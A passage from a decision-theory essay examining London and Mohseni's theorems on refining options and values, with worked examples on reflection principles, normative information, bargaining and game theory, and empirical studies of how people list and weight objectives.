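| 0 or 1 | Tells kindly (8) | Tells (6.2) | 7.1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | Tells kindly (8) | Stays silent (4.2) | 6.1 | −0.1 |
| 4 | Stays silent (4.2) | Stays silent (4.2) | 4.2 | −2 |

A mild bias does no harm because it doesn't change what the agent does. With a drop of 3, the agent loses a little by refining its values, and with a drop of 4 it loses 2 points.

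Obeying the refinement reflection principle would make things worse. With a drop of 3, the agent expects its rating of Tell to fall from 6.2 to 3.2, so it would have to lower the rating now. It would then prefer to stay silent at once, which is 2 points worse by its original values. It would also calculate that refining brings a gain of 0.4.

The agent has better remedies. If it remembers its bias, it can add the 3 points back before it chooses. It can also promise to tell its friend, and only then start thinking about how. The dread affects both versions equally, so the agent will still pick the kinder one if there is one, which restores the full gain of 0.9.

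Manipulation can work in the opposite direction. At an honesty weight of 0.3, refining Tell is normally worth 1.1 points. Suppose the agent does its thinking with a persuasive colleague who wants the friend to know and who raises the agent's ratings of telling by 3. The agent will then tell even when it finds no kind way to do so, and the gain falls to 0.1.

### When the averages match and the agent still loses

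In those cases the agent violates London and Mohseni's principle, so their theorem does not apply. But an agent can also lose while satisfying the principle. Suppose the weight is again 0.7 and the two versions of telling hardly differ. The agent's mood on the day will raise or lower its ratings of both by 3, with equal probability. It will therefore rate Tell at about 9.2 or 3.2, which averages 6.2, as the principle requires.

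The agent will tell if it is in a good mood and stay silent if it is in a bad one. Its later ratings of these choices are 9.2 and 4.2, an average of 6.7, so refining seems to bring half a point over the 6.2 it expects from telling now. But its present values rate telling at 6.2 whatever its mood, and silence at 4.2. The average is then 5.2, so the agent expects to lose a full point by thinking first.

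The theorem still holds, because it measures the gain by the agent's later ratings. For refining to be a gain by its present values too, the agent needs something closer to van Fraassen's original principle. It must be willing now to treat Tell as worth 3.2, on the supposition that it will later rate Tell at 3.2, and likewise for every other act it might choose. An agent that knows about its moods isn't willing to do this, and shouldn't be. So the theorem gives an agent a reason, by its present values, to refine only if it regards its later self as a better judge.

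### Experiences that change the person

The reflection principle is harder to apply to experiences that L. A. Paul calls transformative, such as having a child. If people can't fully anticipate how such an experience will change them, they can't calculate the average that their present rating is supposed to match.

Matching present values to expected later ones is also difficult when the later values depend on the choice being made. Suppose a woman now rates a life with children at 5 and a life without them at 6. If she has children, she expects to rate a life with them at 9 and a life without them at 4. If she doesn't, she expects to rate them at 4 and 8. Under Reflection, she should match her later ratings, but she has a different set to match for each choice. Asking parents doesn't settle it, because the experience has changed them too. Their happiness is good evidence that she would later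 approve of having had children, but weaker evidence about what she should want now.

London and Mohseni set these cases aside. In their model the agent finishes thinking before it acts, so there is only one later rating to match. The restriction is reasonable, but its boundary isn't sharp. Someone who spends a month looking after her sister's children in order to decide may learn what she values or come to value something new, and she might not be able to tell which.

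### Is it always worth learning how to decide?

The problem so far has been that a later self may be wrong. In *The Value of Normative Information*, Russell (2021) removes this problem by imagining an oracle that is always right about how one ought to choose, and asks whether an agent should want to consult it.

Rita can keep a sticker, which is worth 32 to her, or give it up for an even chance of a mug worth 96. By expected utility the gamble is worth 48, so she should take it. But she thinks there is an even chance that a risk-averse theory is correct instead. On that theory, an act's value is the value of its worst outcome plus each possible improvement multiplied by the square of its probability. The gamble is then worth only (1/2)² × 96 = 24, so she should keep the sticker. After asking the oracle, she will gamble if expected utility theory is right and keep the sticker if it is wrong.

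| Option | Expected utility | Risk-averse value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 48 | 24 | 36 |
| Pass | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Ask the oracle | 40 | 22 | 31 |

Both theories rank asking the oracle below gambling, so no method of combining these figures will favour asking if it respects that agreement. This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, which covers only agents that are certain to keep maximising expected utility.

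Russell traces the problem to using each theory to evaluate cases in which it is false. If expected utility theory is wrong, Rita has no reason to care how her actions rate under it. So she should rate each option by expected utility assuming expected utility theory is right, rate it by the risk-averse theory assuming that theory is right, and average the two ratings. The oracle now scores (48 + 32)/2 = 40, which beats gambling at 36.

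The earlier figure for learning the weight of honesty depends on the same step. An agent that asks whether the weight is 0.3 or 0.7 will stay silent half the time and tell half the time. If it judges this whole plan by a weight of 0.3, the plan is worth 4.8, and by 0.7 it is worth 5.2. The average is 5, so asking seems pointless. The gain of 1 point appears only when the agent judges staying silent by 0.3 and telling by 0.7, the weights that would be right when it takes each action.

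Russell proves that this pattern is general. Under some technical conditions, learning which normative theory is correct is always worthwhile exactly when the agent *hedges*. An agent hedges if it combines the verdicts of all the theories it thinks might be right, assessing each theory's verdict on the supposition that the theory is true, and gives every theory at least enough weight to break a tie. An agent that follows only its favourite theory doesn't hedge. The result also covers theories that disagree about how good or bad outcomes are, such as how bad animal suffering is, so it applies to uncertainty about values.

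### Where two kinds of information conflict

Russell proves that an agent who thinks risk aversion might be rational can't consistently hold both this principle and the natural further principle that learning ordinary facts is always worthwhile.

In his example, Rico is unsure whether expected utility theory or the same risk-averse theory is correct. He can pass and get 23 for certain, or take a gamble whose outcome depends on two fair coins and on which theory is right.

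| Coins | Payoff if expected utility theory is right | Payoff if the risk-averse theory is right |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 23 | 96 |
| Heads, tails | 23 | 0 |
| Tails, either | 23 | 32 |

He can also look at the first coin for free before he decides. The argument has three steps:

1. Before he looks, the gamble is worth 23 on expected utility theory and 22 on the risk-averse theory. Passing is as good on one and better on the other, so an agent that hedges prefers to pass.
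2. If the first coin lands heads, the gamble is worth 23 and 24. If it lands tails, the gamble is worth 23 and 32. He will gamble in either case.
3. So looking leads him to gamble whatever he sees, and he now ranks gambling below passing. He should refuse to look.

Any positive credence in the risk-averse theory, however small, can create such cases for Rico, because it can break a tie. Russell finds the conflict puzzling and doesn't know which principle to give up. One could deny that normative information is always valuable, or accept that an agent uncertain about risk should sometimes avoid learning facts.

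The proof covers uncertainty about how to choose under risk. More exactly, it applies whenever at least one of the theories an agent is unsure between lets its ranking of two acts depend on what would happen in cases where both acts have the same result. Theories that favour caution allow this, unlike expected utility theory. Russell notes that the proof leaves room for valuing both empirical information and information about how good outcomes are. The proof therefore does not apply to an agent that is sure it should maximise expected utility and unsure only whether honesty has a weight of 0.3 or 0.7.

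But an agent can also be unsure how much risk it is willing to bear. If it treats caution as something it may or may not value, as some people surely do, the conflict applies to its own values too. Russell adds that MacAskill and colleagues' case for moral information assumes expected-value reasoning, so it doesn't apply to agents who are unsure about that reasoning.

### Harris on free lessons in decision theory

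In the master's thesis *Normative Uncertainty & Information Value*, Harris (2021) asks a similar question about research into decision-making. In the first of its three essays, Harris sets aside uncertainty about values and asks when an agent that is unsure how to decide should accept free information.

Harris assumes only that the agent never rates an act above its best possible outcome or below its worst. Free information is then sure to be worth having if no possible message would make the agent rate its best act lower than it rates its best act now. If some message would lower that rating, an agent that rates everything by its worst case, as the assumption permits, would refuse the information.

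This condition is demanding. The photographer's good forecast fails it because bad news lowers the worth of his best option from 4 to 0, but the forecast still brings him an expected gain of 0.25. So the condition identifies information that an agent would accept under *every* such rule, but plenty of information that fails it is still valuable to an agent that maximises expected utility.

The essay ends with a case closely related to the refinement reflection principle. An agent is almost certain of expected utility theory but has a tiny credence in Maximax, which rates each act by its best possible outcome. Her library stocks textbooks from the propaganda division of the Maximax Church, and she knows they will raise her credence in Maximax. Reading these books will make her rate her acts more highly, so under Harris's formula she should choose them over unbiased ones.

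Harris replies that the agent's beliefs are irrational, since she knows which way the books will move her and hasn't already taken this into account. This reply appeals to reflection, but the fault lies in the formula, which counts her inflated later ratings as a benefit. If the books persuade people whether or not Maximax is true, then being persuaded is no evidence for it, and she would be wrong to become more confident in Maximax today. She can coherently predict that propaganda would work on her and decline to read it.

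Harris doubts that the results extend neatly to uncertainty about values. The results require a common scale for comparing the rival views, and the second essay argues that such comparisons are possible only sometimes, so any extension would have to be made case by case.

### Why some agents refuse free facts

An agent with imprecise credences or utilities can have reason to refuse free information even if it doesn't doubt expected utility theory. London and Mohseni credit Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld with showing that Good's guarantee can fail for imprecise credences. Harris cites these three, along with Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele, for the point that such agents may reject free information.

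The same thing can happen with weights. Suppose the agent permits any honesty weight from 0.3 to 0.7. It has a sealed letter for its friend, which is equally likely to be brutally honest (10 for honesty, 0 for kindness) or sweetly evasive (0 for honesty, 10 for kindness). It can send the letter or make a vague remark that scores 4.5 on both values.

| Act | w = 0.3 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
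| Send the letter unopened | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Make the remark | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Send it, knowing it is honest | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Send it, knowing it is evasive | 7 | 5 | 3 |

While the letter is sealed, sending it is better than making the remark at every permitted weight. Once the agent opens it, whichever letter it finds, sending is better at some weights and the remark at others, so Levi's rule permits both. Suppose the agent then applies a second-order value of caution and picks the act whose lowest worth across the permitted weights is highest. It will make the remark, whose lowest worth is 4.5, compared with 3 for sending. The agent knows this in advance, and opening the letter would leave it half a point worse off at every permitted weight. It should therefore leave the letter sealed, and even give up a little to keep it sealed.

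An agent with one settled weight would never lose by looking. At 0.3, it would make the remark if the letter was honest and send the letter if it was evasive, for an expected value of 5.75. The agent without a settled weight loses because it evaluates the sealed letter at one weight at a time, where the good and bad possibilities cancel out, but evaluates the open letter at whichever weight makes it look worst. The figures are the same if the weight is replaced with an imprecise credence in some claim, and the letter with a ticket that pays 10 if the claim is true or 10 if it is false, depending on a fair coin.

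Harris quotes several theorists who find it plainly irrational to refuse free information. The agent could avoid refusing by resolving to send the letter regardless of its contents, which Levi's rule would still permit after the agent read it. Opening the letter does no harm if the agent can trust itself to keep that resolution. Otherwise, refusing seems a reasonable response to a weakness the agent knows it has.

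### What this means for Levi's agent

London and Mohseni say their results apply within Levi's framework. Theorem 4 does apply to each permitted weight separately, but the agent doesn't base its choice on any single one.

Suppose Tell scores 5 on both values and the only alternative is the remark. Thinking has two equally likely results. In one, the two versions of Tell score 10.2 and 9.8 for honesty, and both score 0 for kindness. In the other, the honesty and kindness scores are swapped. In each case the agent is equally likely to carry out either version. The conditions of Theorem 4 then hold at every weight from 0.3 to 0.7, so an agent using any one of these weights would expect a strict gain from thinking. But the cautious agent will make the remark whatever it finds, and end up with 4.5 instead of 5 at every weight.

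Refining can also create a dilemma. If Tell splits into a brutal version scoring 10 and 0 and an evasive one scoring 0 and 10, an agent that had one clearly best act now has two admissible ones, each worth only 3 at one end of the agent's range. If the agent is willing to let a coin toss decide between them, it can get its 5 points back.

Theorem 9 is safer for such an agent, because if refining reveals an act that is strictly best on every value, that act is the only admissible one, and the agent will choose it whatever second-order value it applies. But to know whether refining is worthwhile when no such act turns up, an agent of Levi's kind also has to predict which second-order value it will apply afterwards.

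## Two agents who refine: games and bargaining

In Good's theorem, learning something changes only what the agent does. When other people learn it too, or can see that the agent has learned it, they may also act differently, and free information can then leave everyone worse off. London and Mohseni nevertheless present two theorems about what two agents can gain by refining. Both need more conditions than the single-agent theorem, and both proofs have gaps.

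### Why free news can hurt

Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, imagined people who trade corn before they know what the harvest will be. Each has 100 units now and will get 200 in a good year (probability 0.6) or 80 in a bad one. A claim to one unit of corn only in a good year trades for 0.3 units of present corn, and a claim to one unit only in a bad year trades for 0.5.

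Suppose one person secretly learns that the year will be good. He knows his claims to 80 units of bad-year corn are worthless, so he can sell them for 40 units of present corn and trade that for another 133 units of good-year corn. The chance to learn in secret what kind of year is coming raises his expected utility from 9.54 to 10.21. But if everyone hears the news, nobody will buy the worthless claims. Prices adjust, people eat what they grow, and expected utility stays at 9.54.

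Public news does harm when people's harvests differ. Hirshleifer argued that risk-averse people would then pay an informed outsider to keep quiet until they had traded. Suppose, with made-up figures, that one farmer will harvest 196 bushels of corn in a wet year and 4 in a dry one, and that her neighbour's figures are the reverse. Wet and dry years are equally likely, and each farmer's utility is the square root of the corn she ends up with. If they agree in advance to pool their harvests, each gets 100 bushels, for a utility of 10. If a forecaster announces the weather first, the lucky farmer won't agree to share, so each farmer has an even chance of a utility of 14 or 2, which averages 8. Either farmer would give up as many as 36 of her 100 bushels to keep the forecaster quiet, since the remaining 64 also give a utility of 8.

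This is consistent with Good's theorem, which assumes the options stay the same. The forecast removes an option, because a farmer can't insure against weather that everyone knows. If a farmer heard the forecast in secret and her neighbour suspected nothing, she could still pool in a bad year and refuse in a good one, for an average of 12.

People can also use public news to prepare, a benefit these examples leave out. *The Two Faces of Information* combines both effects in one model and works out when insurance through trade is worth more than the chance to prepare. In those cases, public information is undesirable even if it is free and precise.

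### Refining can hurt too

Noticing a finer distinction can do similar damage. Suppose two flatmates have each agreed to clean half the flat. Each could clean thoroughly or skimp, but neither has thought about the difference, and each is equally likely to do either. The table gives the first flatmate's payoff, then the second's.

| | Second is thorough | Second skimps |
|---|---|---|
| First is thorough | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
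| First skimps | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Before refining, each expects the average of 3, 0, 4 and 1, which is 2. If only the first flatmate notices the distinction, she will skimp and expect 2.5, a gain of half a point, in line with the single-agent theorem. Her flatmate's expected payoff falls to 0.5. If both notice, both skimp and each gets 1.

The refined game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each flatmate valued cleaning at the average of its versions, so neither violated the refinement reflection principle. They lose anyway because both change what they do, and the single-agent theorem assumes that the other person's behaviour stays fixed.

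### The arborist and the baker

London and Mohseni's own example turns out better. An arborist and a baker both want the same orange. If a whole orange is worth 6 points to each of them, an equal split gives them 3 each, and one can gain only what the other loses. But suppose the baker needs only the rind and the arborist only the inside. If they peel the orange, each can have everything she wanted, and both payoffs double to 6. Teachers of negotiation have long told versions of this story.

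A game is *zero-sum* if the players' payoffs always add up to zero. Dividing the orange is equivalent to a zero-sum game, because the payoffs always add up to 6 and subtracting 3 from each doesn't change how the two should play. The conflict was real under the description they started with but disappeared under a finer one. London and Mohseni have one theorem about zero-sum games and another about bargaining.

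### Zero-sum games

A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies such that neither player could do better by changing only her own. Theorem 10 concerns a zero-sum game in which each player has two acts and one player, the refiner, splits one of hers into two versions. Each version may turn out to be worth a little more or less to either player than the original act. The theorem has three conditions:

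1. Each of these shifts averages zero, as the refinement reflection principle requires.
2. Both players think the two versions may differ in value.
3. The refinement is *non-adversarial*, meaning that the refiner's shifts and the opponent's shifts do not have a negative covariance. Good surprises for one player must not tend to be bad surprises for the other.

The proof shows that the players' total expected payoff rises above zero if they play the equilibrium with the highest total. It also assumes that the two versions are interchangeable beforehand, so neither player has reason to expect more from one than from the other.

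Matching pennies, in which each player shows heads or tails, is a good test. The refiner wins a point from her opponent if the coins match and loses one if they don't. In equilibrium, both players show heads half the time and have an expected payoff of 0. The refiner then notices that she can show heads with her left hand or her right. Each way of showing heads shifts each player's payoff by an independent amount, drawn uniformly between −e and e. The shift doesn't depend on what the opponent shows.

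The refiner uses whichever version of heads is worth more to her. The larger of two such amounts averages e/3, and she still shows heads half the time in equilibrium, so she expects to gain e/6. She chooses the hand without considering what it is worth to her opponent, so his shift still averages zero and the expected total rises by e/6.

She can't collect her whole advantage because he adjusts. Suppose the left hand adds 0.4 to her payoff and the right hand subtracts 0.2. She uses the left, and he responds by showing heads only 40% of the time instead of 50%. Heads and tails are then both worth 0.2 to her, half of the 0.4 that the left hand added.

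If the shifts can also vary with what the opponent shows, her expected gain for small e is 7e/60 instead of e/6, and his is still zero to first order.

London and Mohseni claimed in version 4 of their paper that both players gain in expectation. Matching pennies is a counterexample, and in the revised version they claim a gain only for the two players combined.

### When the total doesn't rise

The opponent's gain or loss depends on whether the refiner's good surprises are also good for the opponent. In matching pennies, the refiner expects e/6 either way.

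| Average change for the opponent when a version is worth 1 point more to the refiner | Refiner's gain | Opponent's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | e/6 | e/6 | e/3 |
| 0 | e/6 | 0 | e/6 |
| −0.5 | e/6 | −e/12 | e/12 |
| −1 | e/6 | −e/6 | 0 |

The last row is like chess between players who care only about winning. A player who discovers that she can attack on either side of the board has refined her options and may well win more often, but every extra win is an extra loss for her opponent. The rules make chess zero-sum under any description, so no refinement can raise the total. The orange was zero-sum only because the arborist and the baker had described it too coarsely, and Theorem 10 applies to conflicts of that kind. Players may not know in advance which kind of conflict they are in.

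In the third row, the total rises even though the opponent tends to lose, so the non-adversarial condition is stricter than it has to be in this game. But some limit is necessary. When only one flatmate refined, she gained half a point and the other lost one and a half, so their total fell.

London and Mohseni's proof has two main cases. If both players prefer the same version, the refiner picks it and both gain. If they prefer different versions, London and Mohseni claim that the players' combined gain is at least zero on average. This is true in matching pennies with shifts of equal size, where her gain of e/6 and his loss of e/6 cancel out. If his shifts are four times as large as hers, though, the combined gain averages 5e/6 when they agree and −e/2 when they disagree. Each case has a probability of one half, so the overall average is e/6 and the theorem's conclusion still holds. But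 the claim about disagreement is false, so the proof doesn't establish the theorem for other games.

A strict gain also requires that the refiner might use one of the new versions. If the act she splits is so bad that neither version could be worth choosing, the players make the same choices as before.

### Nash's bargaining rule

In a bargaining problem, two parties can have any outcome in a *feasible set* if they agree on it, and otherwise get their *disagreement payoffs*. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed that they should choose the outcome with the highest product of the two parties' gains, where a party's gain is what it would get minus its disagreement payoff. When two people in the same position divide something, this rule gives each half.

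In Theorem 11, two parties in the same position are dividing a single resource. They then discover that it has two parts, which they can divide separately. A party that gets a share x₁ of the first part and x₂ of the second has the payoff

w₁ · v₁(x₁) + w₂ · v₂(x₂).

The weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1 and may differ between the parties. The value functions v₁ and v₂ are the same for both parties and strictly concave, so each further bit of a part adds less value than the last. Before refining, neither party knows its weights, and each expects them to be equal on average. By the theorem, if the parties' weights have a positive probability of differing, each party's expected payoff at the Nash solution is strictly higher after refining.

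The proof starts from the fact that, if the weights differ, the parties can improve on an equal division of both parts by a small trade in which each gives up some of the part it cares about less. They can still divide both parts equally, so refining enlarges the feasible set. London and Mohseni then say that enlarging the feasible set never lowers either party's payoff at the Nash solution, and raises both payoffs if the larger set contains an outcome better for both.

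That last step is wrong. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that exactly one rule satisfies their four axioms, and it is not Nash's. One axiom, a form of *monotonicity*, requires that if the most one party could get stays the same, but the other can now get more for any payoff to that party, the other should not end up worse off. Nash's rule satisfies the other three axioms, so it must violate this one.

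### A party that loses by refining

Suppose the first part is worth √x and the second is worth x, and both disagreement payoffs are 0. Party 1 weights the parts 0.55 and 0.45, and party 2 weights them 0.45 and 0.55.

| | Share of the first part | Share of the second part | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party 1, equal division | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.614 |
| Party 2, equal division | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.593 |
| Party 1, Nash solution | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.556 |
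| Party 2, Nash solution | 0.31 | 0.78 | 0.679 |

The product of the payoffs rises from 0.364 to 0.378, as Nash's rule requires, but party 1 loses 0.058. Strictly, the theorem doesn't cover the value function x, because its graph is a straight line. Here it stands in for a slightly concave function such as x^0.99, which would hardly change the figures.

Party 1 loses because transferring the second part is an efficient way to raise party 2's payoff. Each unit transferred lowers party 1's payoff by 0.45 and raises party 2's by 0.55, however much party 2 already has. The first part compensates party 1 poorly, since each additional unit is worth less than the last. Both parties could have gained, with payoffs of 0.617 and 0.601, if party 1 had taken 60% of the first part and 42.5% of the second. But Nash's rule chooses the division with the highest product of payoffs, regardless of who benefits.

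Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule gives each party the same fraction of the most it could get. Here each party would get 1 if it had everything, so the rule gives both a payoff of about 0.612, which is more than the 0.604 each expected before it knew its weights.

### When the expected gain survives

The theorem is about expected payoffs, so one bad case doesn't refute it. If the two parties are equally likely to have each other's weights, party 1 gets 0.556 half the time and 0.679 the other half. The average is 0.618, which is higher than the original 0.604.

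This depends on the symmetry between the parties. Suppose instead that there are two equally likely results, with the same value functions as before.

| Party 1's weight on the first part | Party 2's weight on the first part | Party 1's payoff, equal division | Party 1's payoff, Nash solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.649 | 0.607 |
| 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.558 | 0.580 |
| Average: 0.5 | Average: 0.5 | 0.604 | 0.593 |

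Each party expects to care equally about the two parts, and the reflection principle holds. Party 1 nevertheless expects to lose about 0.01 by refining, while party 2 expects to gain about 0.017. Letting the weights vary continuously over narrow ranges around these values would not change this. The only asymmetry is that party 1's weights vary a little more than party 2's. Theorem 11 therefore needs some assumption that rules out cases like this.

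One version of the theorem is safe. Suppose that both parts have the same value function v, and that the parties' weights are *exchangeable*, meaning that swapping them leaves every probability the same. Let the disagreement payoffs be 0, and let g₁ and g₂ be the payoffs at the Nash solution after refining. The proof has three steps:

1. Each party's weights add up to 1, so an equal division of both parts is worth v(½) to each party, whatever its weights. The product of the payoffs is v(½)².
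2. Equal division is still available after refining, so the product g₁g₂ is at least v(½)². It is higher whenever the weights differ, because a trade can then make both parties better off.
3. The arithmetic mean of two numbers is never below their geometric mean, so

(g₁ + g₂)/2 ≥ √(g₁g₂) ≥ v(½).

Because the weights are exchangeable, each party's expected payoff equals the expected value of this arithmetic mean. This expected payoff exceeds v(½) if the weights differ with positive probability, so both parties expect to gain. The same proof works when the disagreement payoffs are equal but not 0, provided that one subtracts them throughout and that an equal division is better than no agreement.

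### How much the parties gain

London and Mohseni add a corollary that the expected gain grows as the correlation between the two parties' weights falls. The gain is largest when the weights are opposites, so that one party cares about the first part as much as the other cares about the second. The proof also needs repair, because it assumes that neither party ever loses, but the idea is easy to check in a symmetric case. If a share x of either part is worth √x before weighting, and the parties have opposite weights, w and 1 − w, each gets √(w² + (1 − w)²) at the Nash solution.

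| Each party's weight on the part it prefers | Payoff after refining | Gain over equal division |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.707 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0.711 | 0.004 |
| 0.7 | 0.762 | 0.054 |
| 0.9 | 0.906 | 0.198 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.293 |

A moderate difference in weights produces very little gain, so the inquiry may not be worthwhile for parties with similar values. Even parties with completely opposite interests gain only 41% here, compared with 100% for the orange. The orange is a favourable example because half the rind is worth only half as much to the baker as all of it. With √x, half of a part provides 71% of the value of the whole part.

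### Better self-knowledge or more to trade?

These gains could come from the parties learning what they value, or just from having more things to trade. We can separate these explanations in the orange example by giving the arborist and the baker each discovery without the other. The table shows what each party expects to get.

| | Neither knows which part she needs | Both know which part they need |
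|---|---|---|
| They can only cut the orange in half | 3 | 3 |
| They can also peel it | 3 | 6 |

Neither discovery is worth anything alone. A baker who knows that she needs only the rind still gets just half of it if nobody can peel the orange, and people who can peel it but don't know which part they need can't do better than an equal split. Each discovery therefore makes the other more valuable, whereas for the agent with the hard truth, learning the weight of honesty made it less valuable to look for a kinder way to tell it.

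So self-knowledge matters in bargaining, but this doesn't show that refinement is more than preference learning. If the two agents had known they could peel the orange, they would only have had to learn their weights, and preference learning would account for the whole gain. Theorem 11 adds the discovery that the resource has parts, which is a discovery about the options.

The baker also probably learns nothing about her values, since she presumably already knows that she wants rind for a cake. She may just never have told the arborist, in which case the two gain by telling each other what they already knew. London and Mohseni's model excludes this explanation by assuming common knowledge, so that each party knows everything the other knows about the game. They accept that their results for two agents may be weaker without that assumption.

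A party that has worked out what it wants can have a reason to hide it. Suppose the baker has some use for the inside of the orange, so that the rind is worth 4 to her and the inside 2. The arborist still wants only the inside, which is worth 6 to her. If both are truthful, Nash's rule gives the baker the rind and the arborist the whole inside, for payoffs of 4 and 6. If the baker claims that the inside is worth 4 to her and the rind 2, the rule gives her the rind and a quarter of the inside. Her true payoff rises from 4 to 4.5, and the arborist's falls from 6 to 4.5.

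## What studies of human choice show

The baker who exaggerates her need for the inside of the orange knows what she wants. Many of the results so far similarly assume that the agent can list its values, that its weights stay fixed while it thinks, or that it can trust the ratings it ends up with. Experiments can show how often people meet these conditions, though they can't refute the theorems.

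### Values that people forget to list

Preference learning only works if the right utility function is among the agent's candidates, so it matters whether people can say what they value. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked business students to list every objective that mattered to them in a decision they knew well. The students then read a master list of about thirty objectives, ticked those relevant to them, and marked which of these they had already listed.

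| Decision | Students | Ticked as relevant | Already on their own list | Recognised only on the master list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of MBA programme, looking back | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| The same, executive students | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Choice of summer internship, not yet made | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

In all three studies, the students had missed slightly more than half of the objectives they later called relevant, and many of those they missed were important. The executive students ranked their top ten objectives a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had come up with. Of these students, 35% had failed to list the objective they ranked first, and 79% had missed at least one of their top five. The internship students rated their objectives from 1 to 9, and gave an average of 6.8 to those they had missed and 7.4 to those they had listed.

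Laziness doesn't explain this very well, because the internship students had a week to think, an email reminding them to do so, and a real decision to make. They also didn't approve of every objective they were shown. The researchers added one that no student had mentioned, mentoring other employees, and students rated it only 2.9 on average.

Keeney found something similar when he interviewed 12 executives about the aims of Seagate Software, then a new company. Together they named 39 specific objectives, but each named only 14 on average. The executives agreed that the combined list represented what the company wanted. Their agreement is weaker evidence than the students' ticks, since people in a meeting can easily agree to a list without considering each item.

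These counts probably overstate how many *values* people miss. The internship list included both a better CV and better chances of a full-time job, and most people want the first for the sake of the second. Bond and colleagues deliberately didn't separate ends from means, so a student who listed the job but not the CV counts as having missed an item, even though she may not have left out any value.

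Bond, Carlson and Keeney looked for the cause in a follow-up, *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (2010). They sorted each master list into four categories and found that students concentrated on some and neglected others. In one study, students listed an average of 2.60 objectives from their best category and 0.58 from their worst, where an even spread would predict 1.84 and 1.36. Some of this gap would arise by chance, because a student's best category is by definition the one where she listed the most.

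Their experiments are better evidence. Among 158 MBA students, those given five headings, such as "personal costs", listed an average of 12.7 objectives, compared with 9.2 for those given a blank page. Giving students four examples instead of headings made no significant difference. In a smaller study, 20 doctoral students listed about seven objectives for choosing a dissertation topic, then added four or five more when shown headings. They rated the additions almost as highly as the originals. Challenging people to add more also helped if it came with a warning that they had missed important objectives.

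An ideal agent that knew these results would put some credence in having left out a value, just as de Canson thinks it should for facts. It could also search easily for missing values by going through kinds of value one at a time. The experiments don't show how useful that search would be, though, because a forgotten objective matters only if it could change the choice, and Bond and colleagues did not measure whether anyone chose differently after seeing the master list.

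### Dividing a value changes its weight

Suppose an agent divides honesty into saying nothing false and volunteering important information. If it hasn't changed its mind about how much honesty matters, the weights of the two parts should add up to the weight honesty had before.

Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, found that people's weights don't add up in this way. Participants assigned weights in *value trees*, diagrams where broad objectives branch into more specific attributes. Each tree had three objectives, spelled out in three to six attributes. People gave significantly more weight to the more detailed parts of a tree. This happened with several methods of measuring the weights, though the effect was somewhat weaker when the researchers worked the weights out from people's overall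 judgments instead of asking about each attribute.

A person who refines a value may also reweight it without meaning to. As a possible explanation, Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, assume that people start by dividing the weight equally among the attributes in front of them, then adjust towards their real priorities but stop too soon.

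In the hard-truth example, this can change what the agent does. Suppose honesty's real weight is 0.45, so that Silent beats Tell by 5.2 to 4.7, and that the agent always starts from equal weights and moves exactly halfway to its real ones. With two values, it moves honesty's weight from 0.5 to 0.475 and stays silent. Now suppose it divides honesty into two equally important parts, and each act scores the same on both parts as it did on honesty as a whole. With three attributes, honesty starts with two thirds of the weight and ends up with about 0.56. The agent then tells its friend, which is half a point worse by its real weights.

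The agent also thinks it has gained, because it now rates its best act at about 5.35 instead of 5.1. If it knew about the bias, it could predict that dividing honesty would raise its rating of Tell, which violates the refinement reflection principle.

The extra weight isn't always a mistake. Weber and colleagues' explanation is that spelling out attributes makes them more salient and easier to bring to mind, and Bond and colleagues' students did forget things until they saw them in writing. Someone who had thought of honesty only as not lying might be right to give it more weight when she sees what else it involves. But if the agent had divided kindness instead, the same process would have given honesty a weight of 0.39 rather than 0.56, and the two weights can't both be right. In this model, the agent can avoid the problem by dividing both values into the same number of parts.

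Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998) later reanalysed data from earlier experiments in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* and argued that averages across large groups don't describe what individuals do. *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* reports an experiment in which dividing an attribute could either raise or lower its weight. One proposed cause is that people's answers mainly reflect how they rank the attributes, and only partly how much more one matters than another.

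This could work in both directions. Suppose someone gives 100 points to whatever she ranks first, 60 to the second and 50 to the third, and then rescales the points to add up to 1. She divides honesty into two equal parts, each of which matters less to her than kindness.

| Real weight of honesty | Stated weight, undivided | Stated weight, divided in two |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.625 | 0.52 |
| 0.45 | 0.375 | 0.52 |

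Dividing honesty lowers its weight in the first row and raises it in the second. After the division her answers are the same in both rows, because the three attributes have the same ranking.

None of this can happen to an ideal agent, whose weights add up however it divides its values. But it limits how far people can use London and Mohseni's theorem as advice. The theorem is about dividing acts and keeps the weights fixed. Someone who thinks hard about how to tell her friend the truth gently may think of several new aspects of kindness and none of honesty, and so give kindness more weight.

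Dividing acts can also lead people to misweight their values, because it can change the gap between the best and worst option on a value. People often set weights by comparing these gaps, and on that method a value needs more weight when its gap widens. In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, von Nitzsch and Weber (1993) found that people adjusted their weights too little when the researchers changed the gap, with both methods they tested.

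In the original example, Tell and Silent are 5 points apart on both honesty and kindness, so equal weights are correct on either method. Suppose the agent looks more closely and finds that telling would score −3 for kindness instead of 2. The gap in kindness is now 10 points, so on the gap method kindness needs a weight of two thirds. If the agent leaves the weights equal, it will still see a tie, although Silent is now worth 5 and Tell only 2.5. Its choice then won't reflect its discovery that the truth would hurt far more than it thought.

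### Exercises for patients

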